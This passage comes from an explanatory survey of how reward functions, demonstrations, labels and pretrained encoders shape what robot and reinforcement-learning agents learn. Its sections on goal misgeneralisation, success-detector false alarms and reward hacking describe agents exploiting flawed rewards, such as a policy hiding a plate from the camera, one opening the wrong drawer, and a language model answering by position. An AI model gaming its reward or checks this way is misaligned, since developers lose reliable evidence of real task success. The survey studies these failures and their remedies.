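The study's explanation for the invalid rewards is more convincing than its count of overfitted ones. Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by asking how good each situation was. One ranked being fed and not thirsty best and being hungry and thirsty worst, and thought avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. This participant gave a hungry agent that wasn't thirsty 0.3 points per step. The agent's best policy was then to stand at the water and drink forever, because walking to the food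 risked thirst and a loss of 1 point per step. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards add up over time. People who train agents with praise make the same mistake, but these participants knew how the algorithms worked.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models now write reward functions too, usually as computer code that the system tests and revises. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined reward functions from two such systems, Eureka and URDP, on 20 tasks in which a simulated robot hand manipulates objects. Of Eureka's reward functions, 21.2% gave the agent no useful signal, so both its reward and its success rate stayed near zero. Another 10.4% gave high rewards to agents that failed the task. The figures for URDP were 12.6% and 4.7%.

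These numbers come from the developers of a competing method, who report that their own rewards tracked success consistently. Even so, the two kinds of failure need different safeguards. A developer will notice a useless reward because the agent learns nothing, but an exploitable reward, like an over-optimised reward model, looks like success unless the developer separately measures whether the hand did its task.

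A developer can also check a reward function against a person's judgement before using it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a score for how closely the function's ranking of behaviours matches the person's. The score is only as reliable as the person's stated preferences.

### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward function is correct. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and is the only source of points. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere. The agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

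In training, "get the coin", "go right" and "go to the wall" had all earned exactly the same reward. To test whether the agent had learned to go to the wall, the researchers made the wall passable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. But its value function gave the highest estimates just in front of the wall, and these hardly changed when a coin was visible. The agent's policy and value function had learned different substitutes for the coin.

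When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it in the test, and more random levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment but scattered the coins over the last 20% of the level during training, which was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. A similar change was less effective in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region in the upper right corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

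Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few varied levels may not be enough to teach the right goal. Suppose the best possible return in each level is 1 and the worst is 0, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. An agent that always heads for the corner then averages at most 0.01 below the best possible return, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best can leave the agent with the wrong goal. In their experiments, ordinary training taught the wrong goal in two of three tasks until about 10% of levels separated the right goal from the wrong one, while 1% was enough in the third task.

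To fix this, they choose training levels by regret, defined here as the difference between the best possible return in a level and the agent's current return. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the method finds and repeats those levels. When such levels made up 1% of the original mix, every regret-based method they tried taught the right goal in the task where the cheese is usually in the corner.

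However, the method needs the best possible return or an estimate of it. In a task with keys and chests, one version that estimated it from the agent's own best attempts did worse than ordinary training. The method also needs at least a few levels that separate the goals, or a way to create them, and the reward function must be correct in those unusual levels, where designers are least likely to have checked it.

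When training is consistent with several goals, the one an agent learns depends on which features its network picks up most easily. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour, and crosses attracted them most. The two results suggest that neither colour nor shape matters more in general, and that a designer would have to test the particular network and objects.

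Language models can make the same kind of error. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on questions whose correct answer was labelled A. The reward was accurate for those questions, but the model learned to choose answers by position, and its behaviour also shifted on data outside the training set.

### Goals that nobody put on the menu

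Many agents learn to pursue a range of goals. A goal-conditioned policy takes the current goal as an extra input, so the same robot can move a cup to the sink or to the shelf, depending on its goal. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a compact description paired with a function that measures progress towards it. In the standard setup, engineers fix the set of goals in advance and supply the progress functions. An autotelic agent instead sets its own goals and rewards itself for reaching them.

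An agent that chooses its own goals can still choose only goals that it can describe. Suppose a designer describes each goal for the table-clearing robot as a target position for a cup, given by two coordinates on the tabletop, and counts a goal as achieved when the cup is within 2 centimetres of the target. The robot can set itself thousands of such goals, but it can't aim to stack one cup on another or turn a cup the right way up, because the description doesn't include height or orientation. Since success depends only on the cup's position, the robot may learn to achieve every goal it can set by knocking cups over and rolling them to the target.

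This restriction follows from the definition of a goal. How much it matters depends on the task. Two coordinates are enough for a robot that only has to slide cups around. The error is harder to notice than a misspecified reward, because tests drawn from the same set of goals cannot reveal it.

A curriculum, which sets the order and frequency of practice, can restrict an agent even when the set of goals is complete. Suppose there are 100 goals and time for 10,000 attempts. An even split gives each goal 100 attempts. If the designer instead devotes 90% of the attempts to the ten easiest goals, each of the other 90 gets about 11, and the agent may never succeed at a hard one. Some autotelic agents adjust the curriculum to their own abilities, which avoids wasting practice on goals that are already easy or still out of reach.

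The order of training can also have lasting effects. In Brown and Young's experiment, 96 of the agents learned to find one object and then another, and afterwards they still valued features of the first object that the second one lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, such as their colour, the agents valued that feature more strongly and learned to value the second object's other features much less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order could significantly change what an agent ended up pursuing. A designer who starts with an easy goal to save time may therefore also shape the agent's later goals. However, the study tested small networks in simple mazes, not robots or language models.

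Designers can avoid giving the agent a fixed set of goals by rewarding it for novelty or surprise. But Colas and colleagues point out that these agents don't represent goals, so a person can't ask one for a particular result. A language model can propose the goals instead, but this replaces the designer's omissions with the model's.

Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, suggest that people should influence a self-directed agent's goals without dictating them. Their model is guided play, in which a tutor steers a child's own discoveries. A teacher could influence how the agent describes goals or which ones it practises. This would make the agent more useful to its teacher, but she can only steer it towards possibilities that she has thought of or that the agent has happened to show her.

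### Treating a written reward as evidence

If designers can't foresee everything, an agent might do better not to take their reward functions literally. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, in which the agent treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. It considers many possible true rewards and weighs each one by Bayes' rule:

probability of a true reward, given the written one ∝ prior probability × probability that the designer would write this reward if that were the true one

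To calculate the last term, the agent assumes that the designer had certain training situations in mind and tended to pick a reward function that leads to good behaviour in them. Suppose all the training tables had six plates, and the designer chose between a reward that makes the robot clear them and one that makes it leave them. If clearing a plate is truly worth 1 point, the first reward leads to a result that is 6 points better. Under the choice formula used for preference comparisons, with β = 1, the designer would pick it 99.8% of the time. If clearing a plate truly loses 1 point, she would pick it 0.2% of the time. A written reward for clearing plates is therefore strong evidence that she wants them cleared.

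Now suppose the robot meets a table with a lit candle on it. The written reward gives 1 point for every object removed, so a robot that took it literally would remove the candle. But there were no candles in training, so the designer would have written the same reward whether or not she wanted them removed. If the robot considers it equally likely that removing the candle is worth 1, 0 or −10 points, the average is −3, and it leaves the candle alone.

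Later work used the same idea to make reward design easier. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), people write a separate reward function for each training environment instead of one that has to work in all of them, and the method combines these into a range of likely true rewards. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) looks for new environments that would expose a flaw in the current reward, so the designer can correct it. In tests with a simulated designer, this worked better than picking environments at random or those that seemed difficult. One environment it found was a nearly empty road with two other cars, which looked easy but caused the self-driving car to crash.

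Inverse reward design also has limits. The robot can't be unsure about a feature that its description of the world leaves out, so it can be unsure about candles only if it can tell a candle from a plate. A robot that is wary of everything new may also leave a harmless blue bowl on the table. Even if the robot infers the reward correctly, goal misgeneralisation can still occur, because the policy can still learn to pursue something that only correlated with the goal in training.

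The method also depends on its assumption that designers choose rewards that work well in the training situations. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for treating written rewards as observations, since many of the experts' reward functions worked in some layouts and not in others. But five of the 30 experts submitted a reward function that failed even in the easiest layout, which would rarely happen if the assumption held. Many had scored how good each situation was, even though the agent would add those scores up. An agent that treats such scores as ordinary rewards will draw the wrong conclusion about what the designer wants, even if it applies Bayes' rule correctly.

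## What do demonstrations and labels teach besides the task?

Designers who can't write a reward function for a task can show the robot what to do, or label what it has done. A demonstration is itself a series of labels, since it pairs each situation with an action. But a recording also captures the person's habits, the room and the position of the camera, and it doesn't mark which of these are part of the task.

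### Copying a person

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to reproduce the recorded actions:

loss = sum over recorded steps of the difference between the policy's action and the demonstrator's action

The learner needs no reward function and doesn't have to explore. It also can't tell a good action from a bad one, so it copies both. Suppose the owner of the table-clearing robot always walks round the table clockwise and, in one demonstration out of ten, puts a greasy plate on the clean stack. The robot will learn to go clockwise even when the nearest plate is on the other side, and about one time in ten it will dirty the clean stack. Training it on more recordings of the same person will only make it reproduce the habit and the mistake more exactly.

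A slight tremor in a demonstrator's hand is noise and averages out. But averaging can also create a mistake that appears in none of the demonstrations. If the demonstrator drives past a vase 10 centimetres to its left in half the demonstrations and 10 centimetres to its right in the other half, the action that minimizes squared error is to drive straight at the vase. Policies that learn a range of possible actions instead of one average can avoid this.

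Machines can supply demonstrations too, and learners respond to them differently. In 2021, Mandlekar and colleagues compared human and machine demonstrations in the robomimic benchmark. The human ones came from one skilled operator or from six people of varying skill, and the machine ones from a reinforcement learner at different stages of its training. Algorithms that also learn from rewards did well on the machine data. On the human data, plain cloning usually beat them, and policies with a memory of recent steps had a clear advantage. One likely reason memory helped is that a person may be halfway through a plan that the current state doesn't reveal, while the machine chose each action from the current state alone. A method that works on machine demonstrations may therefore fail on human ones.

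Skilled demonstrators rarely get into trouble, so their recordings seldom show how to get out of it. Suppose a cloned policy makes a serious mistake on 1% of steps and never recovers. In a task of 100 steps, it will spend an average of about 37 in situations that nobody demonstrated. In a task of 200 steps, the average is about 114, so doubling the length roughly triples the time spent off course. A policy that could recover at once would average only 1 step off course in the shorter task and 2 in the longer one. The best-known remedy, the DAgger algorithm, lets the learner act and asks the expert what to do in the situations it reaches. This supplies the missing recoveries but takes up a lot of the expert's time.

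### The brake light on the dashboard

A policy can also learn to copy the right actions from the wrong cues. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images of the windscreen and dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A network trained on the same images with the dashboard covered has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian instead, and it drives well.

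This is causal confusion, in which the policy relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action but doesn't cause it. Ordinary testing won't reveal it, because the light predicts braking just as well in recordings the developer held back. De Haan and colleagues demonstrated the problem by adding the previous action to the input of policies for several simple control tasks and video games. These policies needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as policies without the extra input, or never did. In the game Pong, they predicted held-back expert actions better than policies without the extra input, but scored worse when they played.

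De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, set in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The policy that saw where the car had recently been predicted held-back demonstrations better than the policy that didn't. But when driving, it covered about half the distance (145 versus 269 on the study's measure) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 versus 3.4), although collisions varied widely. A record of the past can therefore help a policy follow a person's plan, as in robomimic, or lead it to repeat its last action.

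De Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can work with any of its inputs hidden, then finding out which inputs it should use. To do this, they either run versions of the policy and compare their returns, or ask an expert about the situations on which the versions disagree most. Asking the expert in this way took far fewer questions than DAgger. However, as *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out, they demonstrated their approach in simplified environments to which they had added the misleading input themselves.

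There is still no general cure. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, note that each known case has needed its own fix, that nobody has shown a fix for one case to work on another, and that the general remedy of questioning an expert remains expensive. They also describe a new case. A large policy controls a robot, an operator takes over when it goes wrong, and a small module learns the correction:

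correction = operator's action − action the large policy had planned

Suppose the policy plans to move 5 millimetres to the right and the operator moves 2, so the correction is −3. If the small module that learns these corrections receives the planned action as an input, it can cancel the 5 and produce the operator's 2. Guo and colleagues proved that learning the correction is then equivalent to learning the operator's whole action from scratch, which a small module can't do from a handful of takeovers. They therefore withhold the planned action from the module. A powerful enough module could still reconstruct the plan, because it sees the same camera images as the large policy, so the remedy depends on keeping the module small. On a real robot, the complete method raised success at inserting a plug into a socket from 10.0% to 53.3% with two hours of human data.

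### When the camera angle predicts the task

In the brake-light example, the misleading cue comes from the demonstrator's own action, but such cues can also come from how people assemble a dataset. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked three policies to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, and all three reached for a can of Coke instead. They had trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings from many laboratories. The spoon task appears in one laboratory's dataset and the Coke task only in another's, so a policy that recognises the second laboratory's surroundings can predict "pick up the Coke" without using the instruction.

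Xing and colleagues identify two causes. Each dataset in the collection has little variety, since moving cameras and furniture between recordings is hard work. By their measure, even the dataset designed with the most emphasis on variety was several orders of magnitude less varied than common image collections. The datasets also have little in common. Only 165 of the collection's 182,158 distinct task instructions appear in more than one dataset.

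They use information theory to show how this creates a shortcut. Suppose there are two equally large datasets that share no tasks and no camera positions, and that task and camera position are unrelated within each. Across both datasets together, the strength of the link between task and camera, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

link = 4 / (D + 4)

Here D is the total variety of tasks and camera positions within the two datasets, measured in bits. One option counts as 0 bits, two equally likely options as 1, and four as 2. If each dataset has one task and one camera position, then D = 0 and the link is 1, so the camera position identifies the task. If each has four tasks and four camera positions, then D = 8 and the link falls to 1/3. More variety weakens the link, but you can still tell from the camera position which dataset a recording came from, and therefore which four of the eight tasks are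 possible.

The datasets have to overlap to remove the link between task and camera position. In Xing and colleagues' second formula, the link vanishes when both datasets contain the same tasks and camera positions. This is too optimistic because proportions also matter. Suppose one dataset has 90% cups and 90% left-camera recordings, while the other has 10% of each. Both datasets then contain every combination, but 82% of all left-camera recordings still show cups.

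To test these ideas in simulation, the researchers trained three kinds of policy to put a bowl on a plate. They used two datasets that each paired certain bowl positions with certain camera angles, then tested the policies with the pairings swapped. In the worst conditions, every policy relied entirely on the camera angle and never succeeded. As the researchers made each dataset more varied or the two more alike, the policies first stopped using this shortcut and then began to succeed, except that more varied bowl positions did not help the one policy that received no instructions. One of the other two policies was π0, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, so extensive pretraining on robot data had not prevented the shortcut.

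When the researchers increased the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle, one policy's success rate fell to zero on tasks filmed from another task's angle. A laboratory that moves its camera whenever it starts a new task may accidentally pair tasks with angles in the same way.

The researchers then trained π0 to put objects on a plate with a real robot arm. In 20 demonstrations the left camera filmed the arm moving a tissue bag, and in another 20 the right camera filmed it moving a snack bag, with both bags on the table each time. When they swapped the cameras, the robot often moved the wrong bag. They tried two remedies: adding demonstrations with a third object that both cameras filmed, and using an image generator to show each original demonstration from the other camera's position. People scored every attempt from 0 (no sign of the shortcut) to 1 (a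 clear case).

| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With generated views | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object never appeared in the test, but it taught the policy that the same task can look different from two angles. Some of the improvement may come from having more demonstrations, although the generated views helped without any new recordings. The experiment was also small, with ten attempts per condition. In another test, pasting objects from one scene into another also made the shortcut less common. Xing and colleagues did not establish which shortcuts policies learn from the full collection, where there may be thousands of candidates, some possibly from the underlying pretrained model. They advise fixing whatever doesn't need to vary and varying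 everything else independently of the task.

### Why most rewarded attempts can be failures

Labels can also judge what a robot did. A success detector, usually a network that watches a video of the attempt, saves people from having to check every attempt themselves. Suppose a robot succeeds on 1% of 10,000 attempts. The detector recognises 95% of successes and wrongly passes only 2% of failures:

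true successes rewarded = 100 × 95% = 95

failures rewarded = 9,900 × 2% = 198

About two thirds of the rewarded attempts are failures, because failures far outnumber successes and the detector mistakes some of them for successes. If the robot succeeded on 20% of attempts, the same detector would reward 1,900 successes and 160 failures.

Success detectors in current research can be less accurate than this. One detector in *GroundedDream* (2026), which trains robot policies on imagined videos, judged 468 of 500 simulated attempts correctly. It missed 8 of the 276 successes, so its other 24 errors must be failures that it judged to be successes, or 11% of the 224 failures. At those rates, the 10,000 attempts above would yield 97 rewarded successes and about 1,060 rewarded failures.

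The damage depends on what the learner does with the labels. Cloning every attempt that the detector passed would mean copying mostly failures. A reinforcement learner instead compares how often different actions earn a reward, and in the first example a success earns it 95% of the time and a failure 2% of the time. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed this case for language models that learn from automatic checks. In their model, the outcome depends on

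J = detection rate − false alarm rate

If J is above 0, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero, and errors in the checks only slow this down. If J is below 0, the share grows until wrong answers dominate. When Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to the checks on programming tasks, accuracy rose or fell as the model predicted. The detector in the first example has a J of 0.93, so training with it should work well even though most of its rewards go to failures.

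This reassuring result assumes that every failure is equally likely to trigger a false alarm. Suppose all 198 false alarms come from attempts in which the robot's arm hides the last plate from the camera. The detection and false alarm rates stay the same, but hiding the plate now earns a reward every time, while real success earns it only 95% of the time. With τ = 0.1, the formula for the optimum of RLHF training gives a policy that would succeed on 99% of attempts if false alarms were random. If they all came from hiding the plate, the policy would succeed on 23% of attempts and hide the plate on 76%. The learner can find this trick without any knowledge of how the detector works, because it repeats whatever has earned a reward.

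### Opening the wrong drawer

Robots do find such false alarms. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet in simulation, with rewards from Robometer, a model that scores a video of a robot against an instruction. Over five training runs, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the rate of opening the upper drawer by mistake also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the simulator determined whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

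The researchers then ran the trained policies on a real robot arm. The robot opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer, and 10.0% after training with the simulator's signal.

A developer could easily miss the problem, since the success rate was rising and Robometer looked accurate. It scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But most failures were attempts that achieved very little, which are easy to recognise. It scored successes above wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

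Luo and colleagues explain the growth of these failures with the same exponential formula. An outcome becomes more common if it scores better than the attempts it can replace. Opening the wrong drawer can therefore become more common if it scores better than fumbling at the handle, even if it scores worse than success. They used this rule to predict which of three arrangements of blocks would lead a robot to stack the wrong block. Training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they predicted, but not in the other two.

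Their remedy is to score each attempt on images altered to put any object the instruction doesn't mention back where it started. The robot then gets no reward for opening the upper drawer. With this change, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9. The method requires redrawing the scene, which is simple in a simulator but harder with video from a real kitchen.

Other detectors make similar mistakes. *Robometer* (2026) reports that an earlier model, RoboReward, often gave full marks for moving the wrong object on a cluttered table. *RoboReward* (2026) shows Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 giving full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it should have placed it, and two out of five to one that had opened a drawer correctly. The most extreme results are in *SOLE-R1* (2026), where GPT-5 and versions of Gemini supplied the reward. Many of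 the resulting policies almost never did the task, yet the model that judged them rated them as successful.

A stricter detector helps when success is rare. *VLAW* (2026) found that a vision-language model passed too many failures when it had to answer yes or no, and far fewer when a "yes" counted only if the model gave it a probability above 0.8. Suppose a stricter threshold reduces detection from 95% to 80% and false alarms from 2% to 0.5%. Of the 10,000 attempts, the detector would then reward 80 successes and about 50 failures, so most rewards would be correct. But a stricter threshold can't stop a trick that the detector passes with full confidence.

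Test results can also make a detector look more reliable than it is. *FailBench* (2026) observes that researchers often create failures artificially for such tests, and that a detector can score well by recognising traces of the method they used.

### Forty-nine words for a kitchen

Many robots learn from demonstrations paired with a written instruction, such as "move sponge near orange can". In *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026) examined the instructions in five widely used robot datasets and found that fewer than 2% in each were unique. The kitchen dataset RT-1 has 3.7 million instructions, but only 577 are different, and they use only 49 words. Some verbs appear with only some objects. For example, the robot often picks up a banana but never moves one. If picking up is the only action paired with bananas, the policy can ignore the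 verb in those instructions.

Annotators describe what the robot did, which leaves out what it should avoid and when it should stop. Fewer than 2% of the instructions contain a negation or a condition, so a policy has little chance to learn what "clear everything except the candle" means. Some labels contain no information, such as the "Test run" labels that *MolmoAct2* (2026) found in crowd-sourced data. Its researchers had a vision-language model rewrite the instructions, asking it for a randomly chosen length each time, and the share of unique labels rose from 22% to 46%.

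The way researchers collect instructions probably shapes the wording. RT-1's instructions follow templates. In SCOUT, a set of dialogues in which people directed a robot in their own words, about 40% of utterances are unique. Its vocabulary is 33 times as large as RT-1's, although the dataset is less than a hundredth of the size. But SCOUT is about navigation rather than kitchen work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the collection method. Wanna and colleagues suggest that recording software could ask people to rephrase an instruction they have used before.

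Policies trained on such labels can be very sensitive to wording. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, tested π0.5, the successor to π0, in a simulated kitchen. The model turned on the stove 100% of the time when told to "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". Training on several phrasings of each task did not solve the problem. A version of π0 trained this way put an eggplant on a sponge in 69% of attempts when the instruction called the eggplant purple, and in 8% when it didn't. Watts and Cui searched hundreds of pairs of phrasings without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the smaller differences they report may be due to chance, but these two are too large for chance to explain.

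Other policies cope with new wording because they pay little attention to the instruction at all. *Colosseum V2* (2026) found that paraphrases reduced the success of π0.5 on single-arm tasks by 19% and that of ACT, an older policy, by 0.3%, and suggests that ACT ignores the instruction. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested directly whether policies ignore instructions by naming a different object, and the policies kept doing the original task. A paraphrase test therefore needs to be paired with one that changes the instruction's meaning, since a policy that ignores language will pass the first and fail the second.

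A policy may ignore language only partly. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowered the success of all four policies tested. A policy may also register an instruction's meaning but fail to use it. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) ran a policy on a paraphrased instruction and, just before the last stage of computing the action, swapped in the internal signal that the standard instruction would have produced. Success rose from 60% to 96%. Other evidence in the study shows that the policy had largely kept the paraphrase's meaning, so the fault lay mainly in the part that turns meaning into movement.

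Watts and Cui change the instruction rather than the policy. They tested many phrasings on a few tasks and had a language model summarise the results in 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" and never writing "dish". They then used these rules to rewrite each new instruction. On tasks not used to make the rules, success with instructions written by ordinary people rose modestly, from 23% to 28%.

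More capable models may need less of this help. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, succeeded in 99.6% of attempts at selected tasks from the LIBERO-Plus benchmark with only a carefully written prompt. The benchmark varies camera positions and other conditions as well as wording, so this figure does not measure language understanding alone.

### Labels that decide what an agent explores

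A label can also tell an agent which differences between situations matter. *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* (2020) used simple comparisons for this purpose. Each label answers a question about two images, such as which one shows the door open wider or which is more brightly lit. From these answers, an encoder learns to describe every image with a separate number for each property. The user then marks the properties that matter, and the agent practises by setting itself random targets for those numbers alone. Its reward is

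reward = −(distance between the current and target values of the marked properties)²

If the user marks the position of a cup but not the lighting, the agent will practise moving the cup to many places and treat a bright and a dim picture of the same table as the same result. Without such labels, it might spend much of its practice trying to reproduce a shadow. But as with goals that a designer describes by hand, the agent can't aim for a result that the marked properties don't capture. According to the study, leaving out a relevant property can slow learning, and adding a misleading one is worse because it can make the agent ignore part of its surroundings.

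The agents needed few labels when those labels marked the right properties. The researchers tested simulated robot arms that had to push objects, pick them up or open a door, with no other reward. The agents learned faster than those trained with three earlier methods that explored without labels, especially when the scene contained distracting objects or changes in lighting. About 1,024 labelled pairs were generally enough, out of the 32,640 possible among 256 images or the 130,816 among 512. For the door, 128 were enough to beat the best-known earlier method. The agents also did well when the researchers left irrelevant properties, such as lighting, unlabelled.

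The choice of what to label mattered more than the number of labels, just as a single well-chosen object was enough to break the link between camera and task for Xing and colleagues. Accuracy also mattered. When the researchers reversed 5% of the labels at random, the learned numbers still had a correlation of about 0.8 with the true properties, but with 10% reversed it fell to between 0.6 and 0.7. They did not test systematic errors, such as a labeller always judging the nearer door to be open wider. The labels for the robot tasks came from the simulator. A person labelled a separate set of photographs of a real robot with five blocks, which gave correlations of about 0.5 to 0.75, but the researchers did not train a robot with those labels.

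## What biases do pretrained modules bring with them?

Pretrained modules, like labels, can influence which differences an agent treats as important. Developers usually train these modules on pictures or text from the internet, without the robot's task in mind. A module can supply the agent's view of its surroundings, suggest what to explore, judge whether an attempt succeeded, or plan and choose actions. How its errors affect the agent's behaviour depends on which of these jobs it does.

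### What an image encoder passes on

A policy receives only the numbers that its image encoder produces, so it can't respond to anything a fixed encoder leaves out, such as a clear glass on the table. An encoder can also make an irrelevant feature too easy to use. Suppose its numbers show the colour of the tablecloth much more clearly than the position of a glass. If the owner always used a blue cloth when she demonstrated clearing glasses, the policy will probably learn to rely on the cloth's colour.

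Pretraining can also help a policy cope with new surroundings. An encoder trained on millions of varied pictures may give similar numbers for the same table in daylight and in lamplight. Most studies of imitation learning and of ordinary reinforcement learning found this benefit. Schneider and colleagues found the opposite for model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns to predict the results of its actions and practises on those predictions. Their agents learned no faster and generalised worse with pretrained encoders than with encoders trained from scratch.

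In *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025) suspected that those tests had been too easy, because the agents had already seen the same kinds of changes in training. Using the same learning algorithm, DreamerV3, they compared its usual encoder, trained from scratch, with two pretrained encoders, DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million unlabeled images, and CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images.

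In one task, a simulated arm picked up objects from a table. When only the objects and their positions were new, the encoder trained from scratch did best, as in the earlier study. When the table also changed from light to dark wood, the agent with this encoder did worse than one acting at random and tended to turn its camera away from the table. An agent with a partly retrained DINOv2 lost only 28% of its return. In a driving task, the agents trained in mostly sunny weather. The from-scratch agent's return fell by 79% in moderately bad weather and by 87% in fog, rain and darkness. The return of an agent with an unchanged DINOv2 fell by 6% and 33%.

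Pretraining helped when the surroundings changed in a way that training had not covered, which explains much of the disagreement. Without such a change, it slightly hurt performance in the table task but not in the driving task, where agents with a retrained DINOv2 earned the highest return. It didn't make learning faster in either task, which agrees with Schneider and colleagues. The evidence comes from two simulated tasks with three training runs per encoder. The pretrained encoders were also larger, so their size may have contributed to the results.

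### Freezing, fine-tuning or replacing the encoder

A developer can leave a pretrained encoder unchanged (freezing) or continue training it along with the policy (fine-tuning). Jones and colleagues compared freezing with fine-tuning the whole encoder and with fine-tuning only the last quarter of its layers. Fully fine-tuned encoders did well in familiar conditions but failed on the dark table and in the worst weather. Partial fine-tuning gave the best results under the hardest changes in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, driving with DINOv2, freezing was better.

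Full fine-tuning seems to have erased much of what the encoders had learned before. The researchers tested how accurately each encoder's outputs could still be used to classify ordinary photographs. This accuracy had a correlation of 0.92 with the return under the hardest changes in the driving task and 0.86 in the table task. Its correlations with the return in familiar conditions were −0.22 and −0.50. These figures are rough because there were so few encoders, but a developer who picked the best performer on the familiar table would have chosen the encoder that did worse than random on the dark table.

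Freezing a pretrained module also has a drawback. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changed only the encoder in a small robot policy. The table shows the policy's average success with each encoder on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm.

| Encoder | Starting point | During policy training | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | DINOv2 | Fine-tuned | 97.0% |
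| Vision transformer | DINOv2 | Frozen | 77.2% |
| Vision transformer | Random | Trained | 78.1% |
| ResNet-34 | ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs | Fine-tuned | 74.5% |
| ResNet-34 | Random | Trained | 82.1% |

The frozen DINOv2 encoder did no better than the same network started from random weights. To find out why, the researchers trained a small network to predict the demonstrated actions from the visual information that reached the policy. Its predictions explained 81% of the variation in the actions when the encoder was fine-tuned and 24% when it was frozen, so the frozen encoder was probably discarding details needed to control the arm.

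Replacing DINOv2 with an encoder pretrained on ImageNet worked worse than replacing it with the same network trained from scratch. Most of the drop was in one group of tasks that share a scene and differ only in the instruction, where success fell from 72.8% to 37.0%. Chen and colleagues think the ImageNet encoder lacked fine detail. But in their own test, they found more information about the actions with the pretrained ResNet (73% of the variation) than with the random one (54%), so the reason for the drop is unclear.

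An encoder can also pass on too much information. A policy succeeded 83.2% of the time when it received all 256 pieces of information that the DINOv2 encoder produced for each camera image, and 97.0% of the time when the instruction helped condense these into 48. Swapping the instruction changed the policy's visual input by 49.7% with the 48 condensed pieces, compared with 5.4% with all 256.

These tests closely resembled the training data, and each policy was trained only once. They show that a frozen encoder can miss details that a familiar task requires, but not whether the fine-tuned encoder would still have worked if the table had changed.

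### The same demonstrations with different backbones

Many recent robot policies consist of a pretrained vision-language model, called the backbone, and a smaller component that turns its output into movements. Xing and colleagues showed how the make-up of a dataset can teach such a policy to choose its task by the camera angle. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) kept the dataset the same and varied the policy. The policies were trained on two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own angle, then tested with the angles swapped. The shortcut rate is the share of swapped trials in which the robot attempted the task that matched the camera angle instead of the instructed one.

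When the angles differed most, the shortcut rate was 99% for π0 and 100% for π0.5, but 0% for SmolVLA, a much smaller policy. When the researchers gave SmolVLA other backbones, its results generally got worse. π0's backbone made SmolVLA the most prone to the shortcut. Qwen2.5-VL had the best scores on general benchmarks, but the policy built on it had a high shortcut rate and seldom succeeded, so developers can't choose a safe backbone by its benchmark scores.

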